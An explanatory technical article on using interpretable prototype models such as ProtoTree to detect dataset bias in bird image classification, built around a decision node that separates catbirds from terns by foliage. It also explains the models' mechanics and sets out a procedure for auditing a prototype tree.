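# Finding dataset biases with interpretable prototype models: the bird classifier that relied on foliage

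## Spurious correlations, dataset bias and prototypes

An image classifier for bird species appeared to use foliage to distinguish a songbird, the Gray Catbird, from a water bird, the Black Tern. Its developers attribute this to the training photographs, where terns usually have sky or water around them (Nauta, van Bree and Seifert, 2020, *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition*).

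A *spurious correlation* is an association between a feature and a label that holds in the training data but is not part of what makes the label correct, and may fail elsewhere. For example, catbirds often perch among leaves, so foliage is a reasonable basis for guessing that a bird is a catbird. But foliage does not make a bird a catbird, and a catbird may also perch somewhere without leaves, such as a jetty.

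Which correlations are spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from the Technical University of Darmstadt, calls a correlation between a feature and the label spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. If the task were to sort the same photographs by habitat, the water would be relevant and the plumage spurious. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, also require that the feature occur with more than one label, so that it cannot determine the label alone. The Darmstadt definition rightly omits this condition. If every catbird in a collection sat among leaves and no tern did, foliage would predict the label perfectly but would still be the wrong basis for it.

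Some of these correlations exist in the world itself, since water birds spend more time on water. Others come from how people collect pictures, as in the survey's example of a photographer's signature that appears only on images of water birds. The foliage cue probably has both causes, because terns live near water and photographers choose which pictures of terns to take and upload.

### A bias in the data and a bias in the model

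*Dataset bias* is a spurious correlation in the collected images, whether or not a model uses it. *Learned bias* is a model's reliance on a spurious correlation. The distinction matters because each can occur without the other. Several papers use "dataset bias" more broadly, for spurious correlations in general, and *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* calls learned bias a "shortcut".

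A dataset of bird images is biased if the catbirds nearly always sit among leaves and the terns nearly always fly over water. A model trained on it could still avoid learning this bias by telling the two birds apart by the shape of the bill and wings. Its answer would then stay the same if someone pasted the catbird onto a lake.

Ordinary training rewards correct labels on average, regardless of how the model reaches them. Ye and colleagues explain that when background and label are closely correlated, a model will favor the background if it is easier to learn, and that neural networks tend to prefer simple patterns, such as a background, over intricate ones, such as an object's shape. A model is also more likely to use the spurious feature when the relevant one is noisier. This seems common in bird photographs, where the bird may be small, oddly posed or half hidden by a branch while the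 sky behind it fills the frame.

Conversely, pretraining can give a model a bias that is absent from the dataset its developers collected. Developers with a small dataset usually take a network already trained on a large collection and fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own images. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, showed that associations from the earlier training can persist after fine-tuning. They trained a model to tell dogs from cats on photographs where people always appeared with the dogs and never with the cats, then fine-tuned it on photographs without any people. The finished model remained highly sensitive to the presence of people. The bird equivalent would be a network that already linked leaves with songbirds before it was fine-tuned on a balanced set of photographs, with as many catbirds over water as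 among leaves.

How much of this inherited bias remains depends on the fine-tuning. In another experiment, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in the pretraining data as an artificial cue, then spread the same square evenly across all classes of the new dataset. Retraining only the last layer did not fully remove the bias, but retraining every layer did. *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data* (Wang and Russakovsky, 2023), which always retrained every layer, reached a more hopeful conclusion. Wang and Russakovsky started from a network trained to classify gender and fine-tuned it on 1,024 face images for each of 11 attributes. The result was more biased than models with a less biased starting point for four attributes, but not for the other seven. More images closed the gap, at about 512 for earrings and about 4,096 for bags under the eyes, and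 so did modest changes to the mix of images. The two papers are fairly consistent if one separates new data that contradict the old cue from new data that never contain it. The dog classifier's new photographs contained no people, so it had no examples from which to unlearn that cue.

ProtoTree, the model with the foliage cue, also began from a pretrained network, which had been trained on iNaturalist 2017, a collection of plant and animal photographs. Nauta and colleagues kept most of that network's layers fixed for the first 30 of 100 passes through the training data, then trained all the layers together. Bird photographs that contradicted an inherited foliage cue could therefore probably have overwritten it, though photographs of terns over water would have reinforced it.

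### Why test accuracy does not expose the problem

Developers usually check a classifier by measuring its accuracy on photographs held back from training. They normally choose these photographs at random, which avoids a skewed selection but gives the test set the same spurious correlations as the training set. High test accuracy therefore cannot show whether the classifier relies on those correlations.

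Suppose that 95 of every 100 catbird photographs show foliage and 95 of every 100 tern photographs do not. The rule "foliage means catbird" is right on 95% of the training set and about 95% of a randomly chosen test set. A model that uses the bird itself and misclassifies 5% of the pictures has the same score, so accuracy alone cannot distinguish the two. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, demonstrated this problem with a toy example. They trained a network to separate drawings of stars from drawings of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. It did very well on new drawings with the same layout but fell to random guessing when the shapes could appear anywhere, because it had learned position and ignored shape. They also cite classifiers that recognize cows on grass but fail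 on cows at the beach. They argue that collecting more data of the same kind does not solve the problem, because large datasets also contain systematic biases.

What does expose the foliage rule is a breakdown by group. Let a group $g$ be one combination of label and background, such as catbirds over water, and let $\ell(f(x), y)$ be the penalty for the model's prediction $f(x)$ on an image $x$ with label $y$. In the notation of Ye and colleagues, slightly simplified, ordinary training minimizes the average over all groups,

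$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{avg}} = \mathbb{E}_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\mid g}\,[\ell(f(x), y)],$$

while the quantity of interest is the loss in the group where the model does worst,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{wg}} = \max_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\mid g}\,[\ell(f(x), y)].$$

The corresponding score is *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the combination of class and background where the model does worst. The foliage rule scores zero because it gets every catbird without foliage wrong. Its average accuracy is still 95% because such catbirds are rare. To compute worst-group accuracy, someone must first know which background to look for and have labels for it.

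### The bird photographs

The photographs in the catbird case come from CUB-200-2011, a standard dataset for telling similar species apart. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, describe 11,788 images of 200 species, with about 60 images for most species. They took the list of species from an online field guide and searched for each on the photo-sharing site Flickr. Several workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then checked every image to remove bad ones. This filtering concerned the birds, and nobody balanced the backgrounds, which reflect where people like to photograph birds.

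Each image is annotated with a bounding box (a rectangle around the bird), the positions of 15 body parts, and 312 yes-or-no attributes, most of them about the color, pattern or shape of a part. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, also lists segmentation labels, which trace the bird's outline, and gives the split as 5,994 training and 5,794 test images. That leaves about 30 training photographs per species, few enough that a handful with similar backgrounds could affect what a model learns. None of the labels records whether there is foliage or water behind the bird. The outline is the most useful label for finding background cues, because it separates the bird from its surroundings pixel by pixel.

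The bounding box is a cruder tool, because a rectangle around a perched bird excludes some of the scenery but still includes plenty of leaves. Developers often use it to crop training images. Nauta and colleagues used it to make four crops of each photograph and kept the full image as a fifth version.

Accuracies on this dataset also call for caution because a network's pretraining data may include some of the test images. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that some of its images also appear in ImageNet, the large labeled collection on which developers pretrain many networks.

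### Feature grids, latent patches and receptive fields

ProtoTree compares features that a neural network computes from images, rather than the pixels themselves, and much of what can go wrong in interpreting the model comes from this. A photograph enters the model as 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer of a convolutional neural network slides small filters over it, often three pixels by three, and records how strongly the pixels at each position match each filter. The next layer applies filters to those records, and so on through dozens of layers. Some layers skip positions, so the grid gets coarser while the information at each position gets richer. ProtoTree's network ends with a 7 by 7 grid that has, in the version for birds, 256 numbers at each position.

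A *latent patch* is the list of 256 numbers at one position, and each photograph has 49 of them. If the photograph were divided evenly among them, each would stand for a square of 32 by 32 pixels. *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks* (Bontempelli, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2022) similarly describes each latent patch as mapping to a rectangular region of the image.

But the region that can influence a latent patch, its *receptive field*, is often much larger than that square. A three-by-three filter depends on a stretch three pixels wide. A second filter on top of it widens this to five pixels, and a third to seven. After a layer that halves the grid, each further filter adds twice as many pixels. In a standard ResNet50, the fifty-layer type of network on which ProtoTree is built, the receptive field is more than 400 pixels wide, which is wider than the whole photograph.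 This is an upper limit, and pixels far from the center of the field may have very little influence. Still, the 256 numbers at a position over a leaf may carry information about the bird beside it, and vice versa.

### Explaining a finished model or building a readable one

One of two broad ways to look for a suspected learned bias is *post-hoc explanation*, which computes an account of a trained network's behavior from outside. A saliency method, for instance, scores each input pixel by its influence on a chosen output, and people usually view the scores as a heat map over the photograph. Such methods work on networks that nobody designed to be interpretable, but the account is separate from the network's computation and may describe it badly. A heat map also covers only one photograph, so a person would have to look at many of them before noticing that leaves repeatedly get high scores.

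The alternative is a model that is *interpretable by design*, in which the prediction has to pass through steps that a person can inspect. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) proposed one for images, the Prototypical Part Network, or ProtoPNet. It learns a set of *prototypes*, which are vectors of the same length as a latent patch, each shown to people as a patch of a training image. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each class, or 2,000 for the 200 bird species. For a new photograph, it compares every prototype with all 49 latent patches, keeps each prototype's best match score, and predicts the species from weighted sums of those scores. During training, Chen and colleagues periodically replace each prototype with the nearest latent patch from a training photograph of its class, so that there is always a concrete picture to show. They stress that, unlike post-hoc explanations,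 theirs are "actually used during classification".

ProtoTree uses the same mechanism and arranges the prototypes in a decision tree, where each branching point tests for one prototype. It needs about 200 prototypes for the birds, few enough for a person to review in an afternoon. Some of the displayed patches show foliage, sky or water instead of a bird. These are called *background prototypes*, a term that describes only the displayed patch and does not imply that the model uses those surroundings.

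Prototype models appeal to people looking for biases because of the claim that a cue the model uses should appear among its prototypes. Bontempelli and colleagues base a method for correcting models on this claim. They write that irrelevant patches of sky, sea or foliage end up as prototypes, and can influence the output only if some prototype responds to them. Nauta and colleagues likewise treat the background patches in their trees as biases that the model learned and that displaying the trees revealed.

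The model's final decision depends on the photograph only through the prototype match scores, so any cue that changes the prediction must change at least one of those scores. However, a person may not recognize the cue in the patch displayed for a prototype. The prototype is a list of 256 numbers, and the rectangle of pixels shown for it is chosen in a separate step that the model does not use when it classifies a bird.

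## How a prototype tree reaches a decision

Prototype models all compute match scores, but they combine them into a prediction in different ways. How a model combines them determines how many patches a person has to read to find a background cue, and whether the absence of a cue can also count as evidence. The main alternative to ProtoPNet and ProtoTree is a later model, *PIP-Net* (Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2023).

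### Choosing a model by how much there is to read

ProtoPNet adds up points, which are match scores multiplied by learned weights. If $d$ is the distance between a prototype and the latent patch nearest to it, the match score is

$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. The score is high for a close match and falls toward zero as the distance grows. In an example from Nauta and colleagues, one prototype has a score of 4.17 and a weight of 1.28, so it contributes 5.34 points to the Lazuli Bunting. That species collects 36.16 points altogether, against 21.86 for the Indigo Bunting.

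A complete account of one prediction has 2,000 such lines, one for each prototype. Chen and colleagues push the weights between a prototype and all other species toward zero, so a reader checking one species can mostly look at just its ten prototypes. Comparing the catbird with the tern would then mean looking at about 20 patches. Searching the whole model still means looking at all 2,000, and much of that would be repetitive because each prototype belongs to one species. Leaves behind 30 kinds of songbird would need at least 30 prototypes. Chen and colleagues also describe an automatic step that prunes prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of species, which they note usually show background. Someone looking for background cues should examine the prototypes before pruning.

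PIP-Net also adds up points, but all species share its prototypes. Each prototype is one of the network's output channels rather than a separate vector that the model compares with the latent patches. At every position in the grid, the model applies a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to one. This divides the latent patch among the prototypes, and training encourages the network to assign nearly all of it to one prototype. The model takes each prototype's highest share anywhere in the photograph as its presence score, between 0 and 1, and multiplies that score by a weight for each species. The weights cannot be negative, and training sets more than 99% of them to zero. For the birds, 495 prototypes remain in use.

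A single ProtoTree prediction uses only about eight prototypes. The comparison below uses figures that Nauta and colleagues collected for the PIP-Net paper.

| Model | Prototypes in the whole model | Prototypes behind one prediction | Accuracy on the bird photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 2,000 | 2,000 | 79.2% |
| ProtoTree | 202 | 8.3 on average | 82.2% |
| PIP-Net | 495 | 10, of which 4 for the predicted species | 84.3% |

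The accuracies are only roughly comparable because Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on photographs cropped to the bird, while ProtoTree was tested on whole photographs. When they trained single ProtoPNets on whole photographs, using other underlying networks, accuracy was between 72.7% and 75.7%.

ProtoTree gives a person the least to read, but its patches may be the hardest to interpret. For the PIP-Net paper, Nauta and colleagues measured how consistently each prototype matches one part of a bird. They took the ten images with the highest score for a prototype and checked how often the matching patch contained the center of the same body part, such as an eye or a wing. On test images this "purity" averaged 0.14 for ProtoTree, 0.46 for ProtoPNet and 0.93 for PIP-Net. Some of PIP-Net's lead comes from a newer type of network, but it still reached 0.65 with a ResNet50, the type that ProtoTree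 uses. One patch may therefore give a person a poor idea of what else matches a ProtoTree prototype. However, purity is based only on body parts, so a prototype that matched leaves every time would also get a low score. Nauta and colleagues mention "tree leaves" as an example of such a prototype.

For a new search, PIP-Net is probably the better choice, since it is more accurate and needs only a couple more patches per prediction. Enouen and Galhotra (2025) chose it to represent prototype models in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, their work on finding and removing unwanted concepts such as backgrounds. However, according to *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on PIP-Net, users often encounter conceptually unclear prototypes in PIP-Net's explanations.

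ProtoTree, the model behind the foliage finding, handles missing prototypes differently from PIP-Net and ProtoPNet. In PIP-Net, a photograph gains no points for lacking leaves, because a missing prototype contributes zero and the weights cannot be negative. ProtoPNet allows negative weights, but its training suppresses most of them. ProtoTree sends a photograph down a separate branch when a prototype is absent, so a person can find a rule such as "no leaves, so probably a tern" at a specific place in the tree.

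### From a photograph to a species

A ProtoTree is a binary tree. Each branching point, or internal node, holds one prototype. The right branch stands for the prototype's presence in the photograph and the left branch for its absence. Each end node holds a list of probabilities for the 200 species. The sequence of tests from the starting point to an end node is a *decision path*. In one example from Nauta and colleagues, the path to the Scarlet Tanager runs through the presence of a red chest and a black wing and the absence of a black stripe near the eye.

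The calculation at a node starts with the 49 latent patches of the photograph. If $z$ is the grid of latent patches and $p_n$ is the prototype at node $n$, the model finds the latent patch nearest to the prototype,

$$\tilde{z}^{*} = \underset{\tilde{z}\,\in\,\text{patches}(z)}{\arg\min}\ \lVert \tilde{z} - p_n \rVert .$$

The bars denote Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the 256 pairs of numbers. Only the nearest patch counts, wherever it is in the photograph, so this step does not favor the bird over its surroundings.

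The distance then becomes a probability of going right,

$$P_n(\text{right}) = \exp\left(-\lVert \tilde{z}^{*} - p_n \rVert\right), \qquad P_n(\text{left}) = 1 - P_n(\text{right}).$$

The probability of going right is 1 for a perfect match, which has distance 0, and falls toward 0 as the distance grows. The routing is "soft", meaning that the photograph goes down both branches at once, weighted by the probability of each.

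The test for presence is quite strict. The network's last layer squeezes each of the 256 numbers into the range from 0 to 1, so two latent patches can be up to 16 apart. Yet the two branches are equally likely at a distance of about 0.69. If the difference were spread evenly over all 256 numbers, each would differ by only about 0.04.

Because of soft routing, every photograph reaches every end node with some weight. The weight of end node $\ell$ is the product of the probabilities along the path $\mathcal{P}_\ell$ that leads to it,

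$$\pi_\ell = \prod_{e\,\in\,\mathcal{P}_\ell} P_e ,$$

where $P_e$ is the probability of taking branch $e$. The prediction $\hat{y}$ is the weighted sum of the lists of probabilities at all the end nodes,

$$\hat{y} = \sum_{\ell} \pi_\ell\, \sigma(c_\ell) .$$

Here $c_\ell$ is the list of 200 numbers the model learned for end node $\ell$, and the softmax $\sigma$ turns them into probabilities.

Consider an invented photograph and a path with three tests, where the end node lies to the right of the first node, the left of the second and the right of the third. Suppose that the distances to the three prototypes are 0.2, 1.5 and 0.1. The probability of going right at the first node is $e^{-0.2} \approx 0.82$. At the second node it is $e^{-1.5} \approx 0.22$, so the probability of going left is 0.78. At the third node the probability of going right is $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.90$. The path probability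 is

$$0.82 \times 0.78 \times 0.90 \approx 0.58 .$$

If the end node gives the catbird a probability of 95%, this path contributes about 0.55 to the catbird's total. The remaining weight of 0.42 branches off to other parts of the tree, with 0.18 leaving at the first node, 0.18 at the second and 0.06 at the third.

Suppose the third prototype responds to foliage, and replacing the leaves in the photograph with water increases the third distance from 0.1 to 1.0. The probability of going right at that node drops to 0.37, and the path probability drops from 0.58 to 0.23. The left branch of the same node now has a weight of 0.40. If a tern's end node lies there, the prediction probably changes to a tern, even though the bird and the other two tests are the same. In a model that sums points over many prototypes, a single background cue would often have less influence, because the bill and plumage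 would still add points for the catbird.

A later critique of the patch display, *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023), squares the distance in ProtoTree's similarity formula, giving the probability as $\exp(-\lVert \tilde{z}^{*} - p_n \rVert^2)$. The original paper does not square it. Squaring makes small distances smaller and large ones larger, so each test becomes more decisive. The path in the example would have a probability of 0.85 instead of 0.58. The more likely branch would differ only for distances between about 0.69 and 0.83. The nearest latent patch is the same under both formulas, so the discrepancy does not affect the critique's argument about where the displayed patches come from.

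### Training the tree

Training sets the neural network's weights, the prototypes, and the species probabilities at the end nodes. It starts with a tree of fixed height, where height is the number of tests on the longest path. A tree of height $h$ has $2^h$ end nodes and $2^h - 1$ prototypes, so height 9 gives 512 end nodes and 511 prototypes. The prototypes start as random vectors, and each end node initially gives every species the same probability.

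Gradient descent trains the network and the prototypes together by repeatedly making small changes in whatever direction reduces the error. The error is the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct species a low probability. The model uses soft routing so that a slight change to a prototype slightly alters the weights of all the end nodes below it. If each photograph went down only one branch, such a change would usually leave the prediction unchanged, and gradient descent would have no direction to follow.

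The end nodes learn by a separate rule, because Nauta and colleagues found that gradient descent gave worse results for them. For each training photograph, the rule takes the probability that the model gave to the correct species and works out what fraction of it came through a given end node. It adds that fraction to the end node's number for that species. Suppose the model gave the catbird 0.60 in total for the photograph above, of which 0.55 came through the end node in the example. The photograph then adds about 0.9 to that end node's number for the catbird. Formally, over the training set $\mathcal{T}$,

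$$c_\ell^{(t+1)} = \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\mathcal{T}} \left(\sigma(c_\ell^{(t)}) \odot y \odot \pi_\ell\right) \oslash \hat{y} ,$$

where $y$ is a list with a 1 for the correct species and 0 for the others, $t$ counts passes through the data, and $\odot$ and $\oslash$ multiply and divide entry by entry. In practice the model updates these numbers after each small batch of photographs, replacing a fraction of the old total each time, which roughly halves the training time.

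End nodes that regularly receive images of one species soon give it nearly all of the probability. If the number for one species reaches 10 while the other 199 stay at zero, the softmax gives that species about 99%. Other end nodes receive almost no weight from any species and stay close to their initial 0.5% for each species. Nauta and colleagues found that most end nodes finish in one of these two states.

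ProtoTree's training error uses only species labels. Apart from the bounding boxes used to crop the photographs, nothing in training distinguishes the bird from the branch it sits on. ProtoPNet's training is a little less open to shared backgrounds because, in addition to the classification error, it has a term that pulls each photograph toward a prototype of its own species and one that pushes it away from the prototypes of other species. These terms would penalize a catbird prototype that matched foliage found behind many songbirds. The same foliage could be a useful prototype in ProtoTree, since a node high in the tree needs a feature that many species share and many others lack.

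### Pruning and replacing the prototypes

A trained tree of height 9 has 511 prototypes, but many lead only to end nodes that favor no species. Nauta and colleagues prune an end node if its highest probability for any species is at most 0.01, twice the 0.005 that each species would get if all 200 were equally likely. If pruning removes every end node in a branch, it also removes the branch and its prototypes. The node above then has only one path left, so pruning removes that node too.

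At height 9, pruning removed 60.5% of the prototypes and left about 202, on average over five training runs. Accuracy stayed at 82.2%, changing only in the second decimal. The final size depends little on the starting height:

| Starting height | Prototypes before pruning | Prototypes after pruning | Accuracy after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 127 | 127 | 41.8% |
| 8 | 255 | 200 | 81.0% |
| 9 | 511 | 202 | 82.2% |
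| 10 | 1,023 | 203 | 82.0% |
| 11 | 2,047 | 207 | 82.4% |

A tree of height 7 fails because it has only 128 end nodes for 200 species. From height 8 upward, the pruned trees have about 200 prototypes. A binary tree has one more end node than internal nodes, so this leaves roughly one end node per species. Most species therefore have a single path, and a photograph that is sent down a different one is unlikely to be classified correctly. If a test on the catbird's path responds to foliage, catbirds over water may be misclassified even when their plumage is typical. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per species, so the failure of one matters less.

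The remaining prototypes are still vectors that belong to no particular photograph. To get pictures, Nauta and colleagues use ProtoPNet's replacement step, which swaps each prototype for the nearest latent patch from the training photographs. ProtoPNet repeats this step every tenth pass through the data, but ProtoTree needs it only once, at the end. By then, its prototypes are very close to real latent patches, at an average distance of 0.002. Accuracy stayed at 82.2% after the replacement.

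This replacement is the basis for the claim that the displayed tree faithfully explains the model. The claim holds for the vector, since the tree uses exactly the latent patch from the chosen photograph for routing, but it does not automatically hold for the rectangle of pixels that a person sees.

### From a soft tree to a single path

Even after pruning, a soft prediction depends on every prototype in the tree, so reading a single path gives only an approximate explanation. Nauta and colleagues therefore tested two ways to make the tree use a single path when it classifies a new photograph.

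The tree can compute all the path probabilities and answer with the end node that has the highest one. It can also use greedy routing, which starts at the top and takes the more likely branch at every node. Greedy routing goes right if $\exp(-d) > 0.5$, which happens when the distance $d$ is below $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. In the invented example, the distances of 0.2 and 0.1 are below this limit and 1.5 is above it, so greedy routing goes right, left and right, and reaches the same end node as before.

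The two methods can disagree when an early test is close. Suppose a photograph goes right at the top node with probability 0.55, and the next node splits that probability evenly between two end nodes, giving each path a probability of about 0.28. The photograph goes left with probability 0.45, and the next node on that side sends 95% of that probability to one end node, giving that path a probability of about 0.43. Greedy routing ends up on the right, although the most probable path is on the left.

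The most probable path and greedy routing rarely disagreed with the soft prediction on the bird photographs. In the results published in 2021, for pruned trees of height 9, the most probable path agreed with it on 99.9% of the 5,794 test photographs and greedy routing on 98.7%, leaving about 6 and 75 disagreements respectively. Accuracy was 82.20% for the soft tree, 82.19% for the most probable path and 82.07% for greedy routing. The path had 8.3 tests on average, with a minimum of 3 and a maximum of 9.

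These percentages measure only how often the final answers match, not whether a single path carried nearly all the weight in the soft tree. Eight tests in a row with a probability of 0.9 each give a path probability of only 0.43, which can easily be the highest of 200 and still leave more than half the weight on other paths. Using greedy routing as the actual classifier makes the path the whole explanation and lowers accuracy by about a tenth of a percentage point. Every prediction then depends on at most nine tests, and a background prototype off the path cannot have affected it.

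The larger loss of accuracy comes from using a single tree. The best conventional network in the same comparison, at the same image size, reached 87.5% accuracy. Nauta and colleagues nearly matched it by averaging five trees, which reached 87.2%, but the five trees have 1,008 prototypes in total and use as many as 45 for one prediction. A person can still read 45 patches for a few doubtful photographs, but searching the whole model systematically is much more manageable with a single tree's 202 prototypes. The cues in one tree may well recur in the others because all five learn from the same photographs.

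### Cropped photographs and restricted patches

Cropping affects what a search for background cues can find. Most of the training images were cropped to bounding boxes, but the test photographs were whole. The bird therefore tends to be smaller in a test photograph, and more of the 49 latent patches lie over its surroundings. Because a node uses the nearest latent patch wherever it is, each extra patch of foliage or sky is another chance to match a background prototype. Such a prototype may be matched more often in testing than it was in training.

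Cropping also limits which image patches can be shown for each prototype. Nauta and colleagues searched only the cropped training images for the patch nearest to each prototype, to make their displays comparable with ProtoPNet's. But one training image in five was a full photograph, from which the tree could have learned a cue far from the bird, such as a shoreline. The display could then show only the closest match that remained in the crops. Someone who repeats the procedure to look for dataset biases would do better to include the full photographs in this search, or not to crop at all.

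ProtoTree's prototypes do not belong to a species, so the latent patch nearest to one, which supplies its picture, could come from a photograph of any species. Nauta and colleagues restricted the choice to species that are still possible at that point in the tree, meaning those that are the most likely at some end node below it. They did this to make the tree easier to read. If all the remaining candidates are warblers, a patch from a warbler is easier to compare with the photograph than a similar patch from a gull.

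The restriction hardly affects the model. It increased the distance between the original prototype and its replacement by 0.00006 on average, probably in part because the restricted and unrestricted searches often choose the same patch, and accuracy was 82.2% with or without it. But it can change what a person sees. At a node that separates only catbirds from terns, the picture has to come from a photograph of one of those birds, including its usual surroundings. The nearest latent patch in the whole training set might come from a different species and show gray feathers instead of leaves. The two latent patches could be almost identical even though their pictures suggest quite different rules to a reader. A simple precaution is to display the nearest patches from all species next to the restricted choice and check whether they also show foliage.

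## Reading the tree and the foliage finding

The foliage finding rests on a single node. Nauta and colleagues published an excerpt from a ProtoTree of height 8, trained on the bird photographs, in which one node displays a green leaf. Photographs that match the leaf go toward the Gray Catbird, and the rest go toward the Black Tern. Nauta and colleagues attribute this split to the sky or water around most of the terns.

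The tree probably has to choose between a catbird and a tern because their colors are similar. A catbird is slate gray with a black cap, and a Black Tern in breeding plumage has a black head and gray wings, so plumage tests higher in the tree may have sent both birds the same way. The tree then uses foliage to choose between the two remaining candidates. A cardinal among leaves would normally have taken a different branch long before this node.

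In the other example, Nauta and colleagues traced the greedy path of one White-breasted Nuthatch photograph and listed five prototypes that the model found in it: a dark tail, a high-contrast eye, a sky background, a white chest and a blue-gray wing. They label the sky a learned bias. Without the sky match, the photograph would have taken a different path through the tree, even if the other four prototypes still matched. Sky is a stranger cue for a nuthatch than foliage is for a catbird, since nuthatches spend much of their time on tree trunks. The sky prototype may separate the nuthatch from a species that people photograph among leaves. It may also respond to something pale and smooth that is not sky.

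Nauta and colleagues did not test whether removing the leaves changes a prediction. They also do not report how many photographs of each species contain foliage, how many photographs the leaf node sent the wrong way, or whether a similar node appeared in their other trees. It might not have, because random variation in training leads to different prototypes in different runs, according to *This looks like what?*, a survey of 53 papers on prototype models (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025).

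The same survey attributes the background prototypes of early models to dataset biases, but it cites only the original ProtoPNet and ProtoTree papers, so it adds no independent evidence. The explanation for the tern is plausible, but it is an interpretation of one displayed patch. Nauta and colleagues write that a background patch is "not necessarily an error in our visualization". Some patches could therefore be errors, and a later critique of the patch display makes this a serious possibility.

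### How two species became "water birds" and "songbirds"

A broader version of the finding is that ProtoTree told water birds from songbirds by the presence of leaves. This wording seems to come from *ProtoTree*, a University of Twente news item from June 16, 2021, about Nauta's doctoral research. According to the item, the model learned to distinguish "a water bird from a singing bird" by the presence of tree leaves. "Singing bird" is probably a literal translation of *zangvogel*, the Dutch word for songbird.

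The sentence is accurate if "a water bird" means one tern and "a singing bird" means one catbird, but a reader could easily think the model sorts birds into two groups. ProtoTree classifies 200 species, as the university also explains, and has no category for either group. A general rule about water birds would need a foliage test near the top of the tree, where it could affect many species, but this one affects only two. In another published excerpt, also from a tree of height 8, a Mallard shares a green prototype with a Ruby-throated Hummingbird, so at least that node does not separate water birds from land birds.

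The university also claimed that showing potential biases has addressed discrimination by machine-learning algorithms. This is an overstatement, because showing a bias does not change the model.

In the poster *Explainable and Interpretable Machine Learning* (2023 or later), Nauta shortens the finding to "leaf instead of bird". This suggests that the bird played no part in the decision, but a photograph must pass several other tests before it reaches the leaf node, and many of those probably concern the bird.

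### A procedure for reading the whole tree

Nauta and colleagues mention analyzing various trees but do not describe a systematic search. Someone repeating the exercise on another dataset can start by listing every prototype in the pruned tree and its position. Choosing only the prototypes that catch the eye would favor a bright green leaf over a dull stretch of gray sky, even though the sky could affect the model's predictions just as much.

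The next step is to look at each displayed patch beside the full photograph it came from, which shows whether a green patch is a leaf or part of a bird such as the Mallard. It also helps to look at the prototype's ten or so strongest matches in other photographs. If they all show leaves on different kinds of plants behind different birds, foliage is a reasonable guess. If half show green feathers, the prototype may respond to color.

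A prototype can look more consistent than it is when only its strongest matches are shown, so it helps to check a random sample as well. *Tell me why* (2025), which presents a different prototype model, took 50 random images for each prototype from those where it had played a role in the prediction, and reports the percentage that showed the most common concept. One prototype matched a bird's breast in every image, and another matched humans in 82% of them. The paper also flags a prototype that responded to text in the picture, such as a signature, as a possible bias in the dataset.

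For a ProtoTree, the sample should come from photographs that reach the node and include some from each branch. Photographs in which the model did not find the prototype matter as much as the matches. If many of the terns that go left also have leaves behind them, the prototype is probably not a simple test for foliage.

The reader can then mark each prototype as bird, background or unclear. Many will be unclear, because a rectangle often contains both a bird and its surroundings. Elhadri and colleagues warn that such patches invite confirmation bias, since a person can pick out whichever element they expected to matter. In their example, a ProtoPNet trained on housing prices produced large patches that each covered several elements of a neighborhood. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, show the same problem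 with a prototype whose heat map highlighted irrelevant background but whose rectangle also included part of the subject, so a reader who saw only the rectangle could have marked it as showing the subject.

It also helps to write down which species each node separates, meaning the most likely species at the end nodes on either side, because the same picture can suggest different things at different nodes. A leaf patch that separates a catbird from a tern suggests that the node uses habitat. If the patch separates two warblers that both live in trees, the prototype might respond to yellow-green plumage instead, since foliage would be a poor way to tell them apart.

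Decision paths show where a suspicious prototype affects the classification of photographs. A tree of height 8 misclassifies about 1,100 of the 5,794 test photographs. For each of these, the reader can find the node where the photograph left the path to its correct species, then count how many photographs went wrong at each node. If many catbird photographs go wrong at the node with the foliage prototype, and most of them show no foliage behind the bird, that node is worth inspecting.

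Checking only the misclassified photographs would miss background cues that happen to give the right answer. It is therefore also necessary to check a sample of correctly classified photographs from each species, especially those whose paths include a prototype marked as background or unclear.

Anything that looks suspicious should be recorded as a hypothesis. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (2025), a paper on detecting spurious behavior in medical models, cautions that unusual reasoning can also be valid but rarely used, and that telling valid from spurious reasoning often takes a domain expert. For instance, a birder might recognize that a patch marked "branch" is actually a leg.

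A useful hypothesis makes a prediction that could be wrong. For the leaf node, one such prediction is that catbirds without foliage go left more often than catbirds with foliage. Researchers can test this by counting how many of each go left and by editing the photographs' backgrounds. The claim that "the model is biased toward leaves" is harder to test because it does not predict which photographs the model will misclassify.

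### Why nodes near the top are harder to read

Nauta and colleagues found that prototypes near the top of the tree are sometimes less clear and meaningful than those near the end. They think this is probably because the tree is binary, so a single patch from one training photograph has to split the data in two. In a fairly balanced tree, the top node sends about 100 species each way, and few visible features are present in half the species and absent from the rest. A node at the end has to separate only two species, and almost any consistent difference between their few training photographs would be enough.

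Training may add to the problem. The test for presence is so strict that a prototype near the top of the tree needs very similar latent patches from many species. The network trains together with the prototypes, so it can learn to produce similar numbers for parts that look quite different to a person. The displayed patch comes from only one of those species, so it may show little of what the prototype matches in the others.

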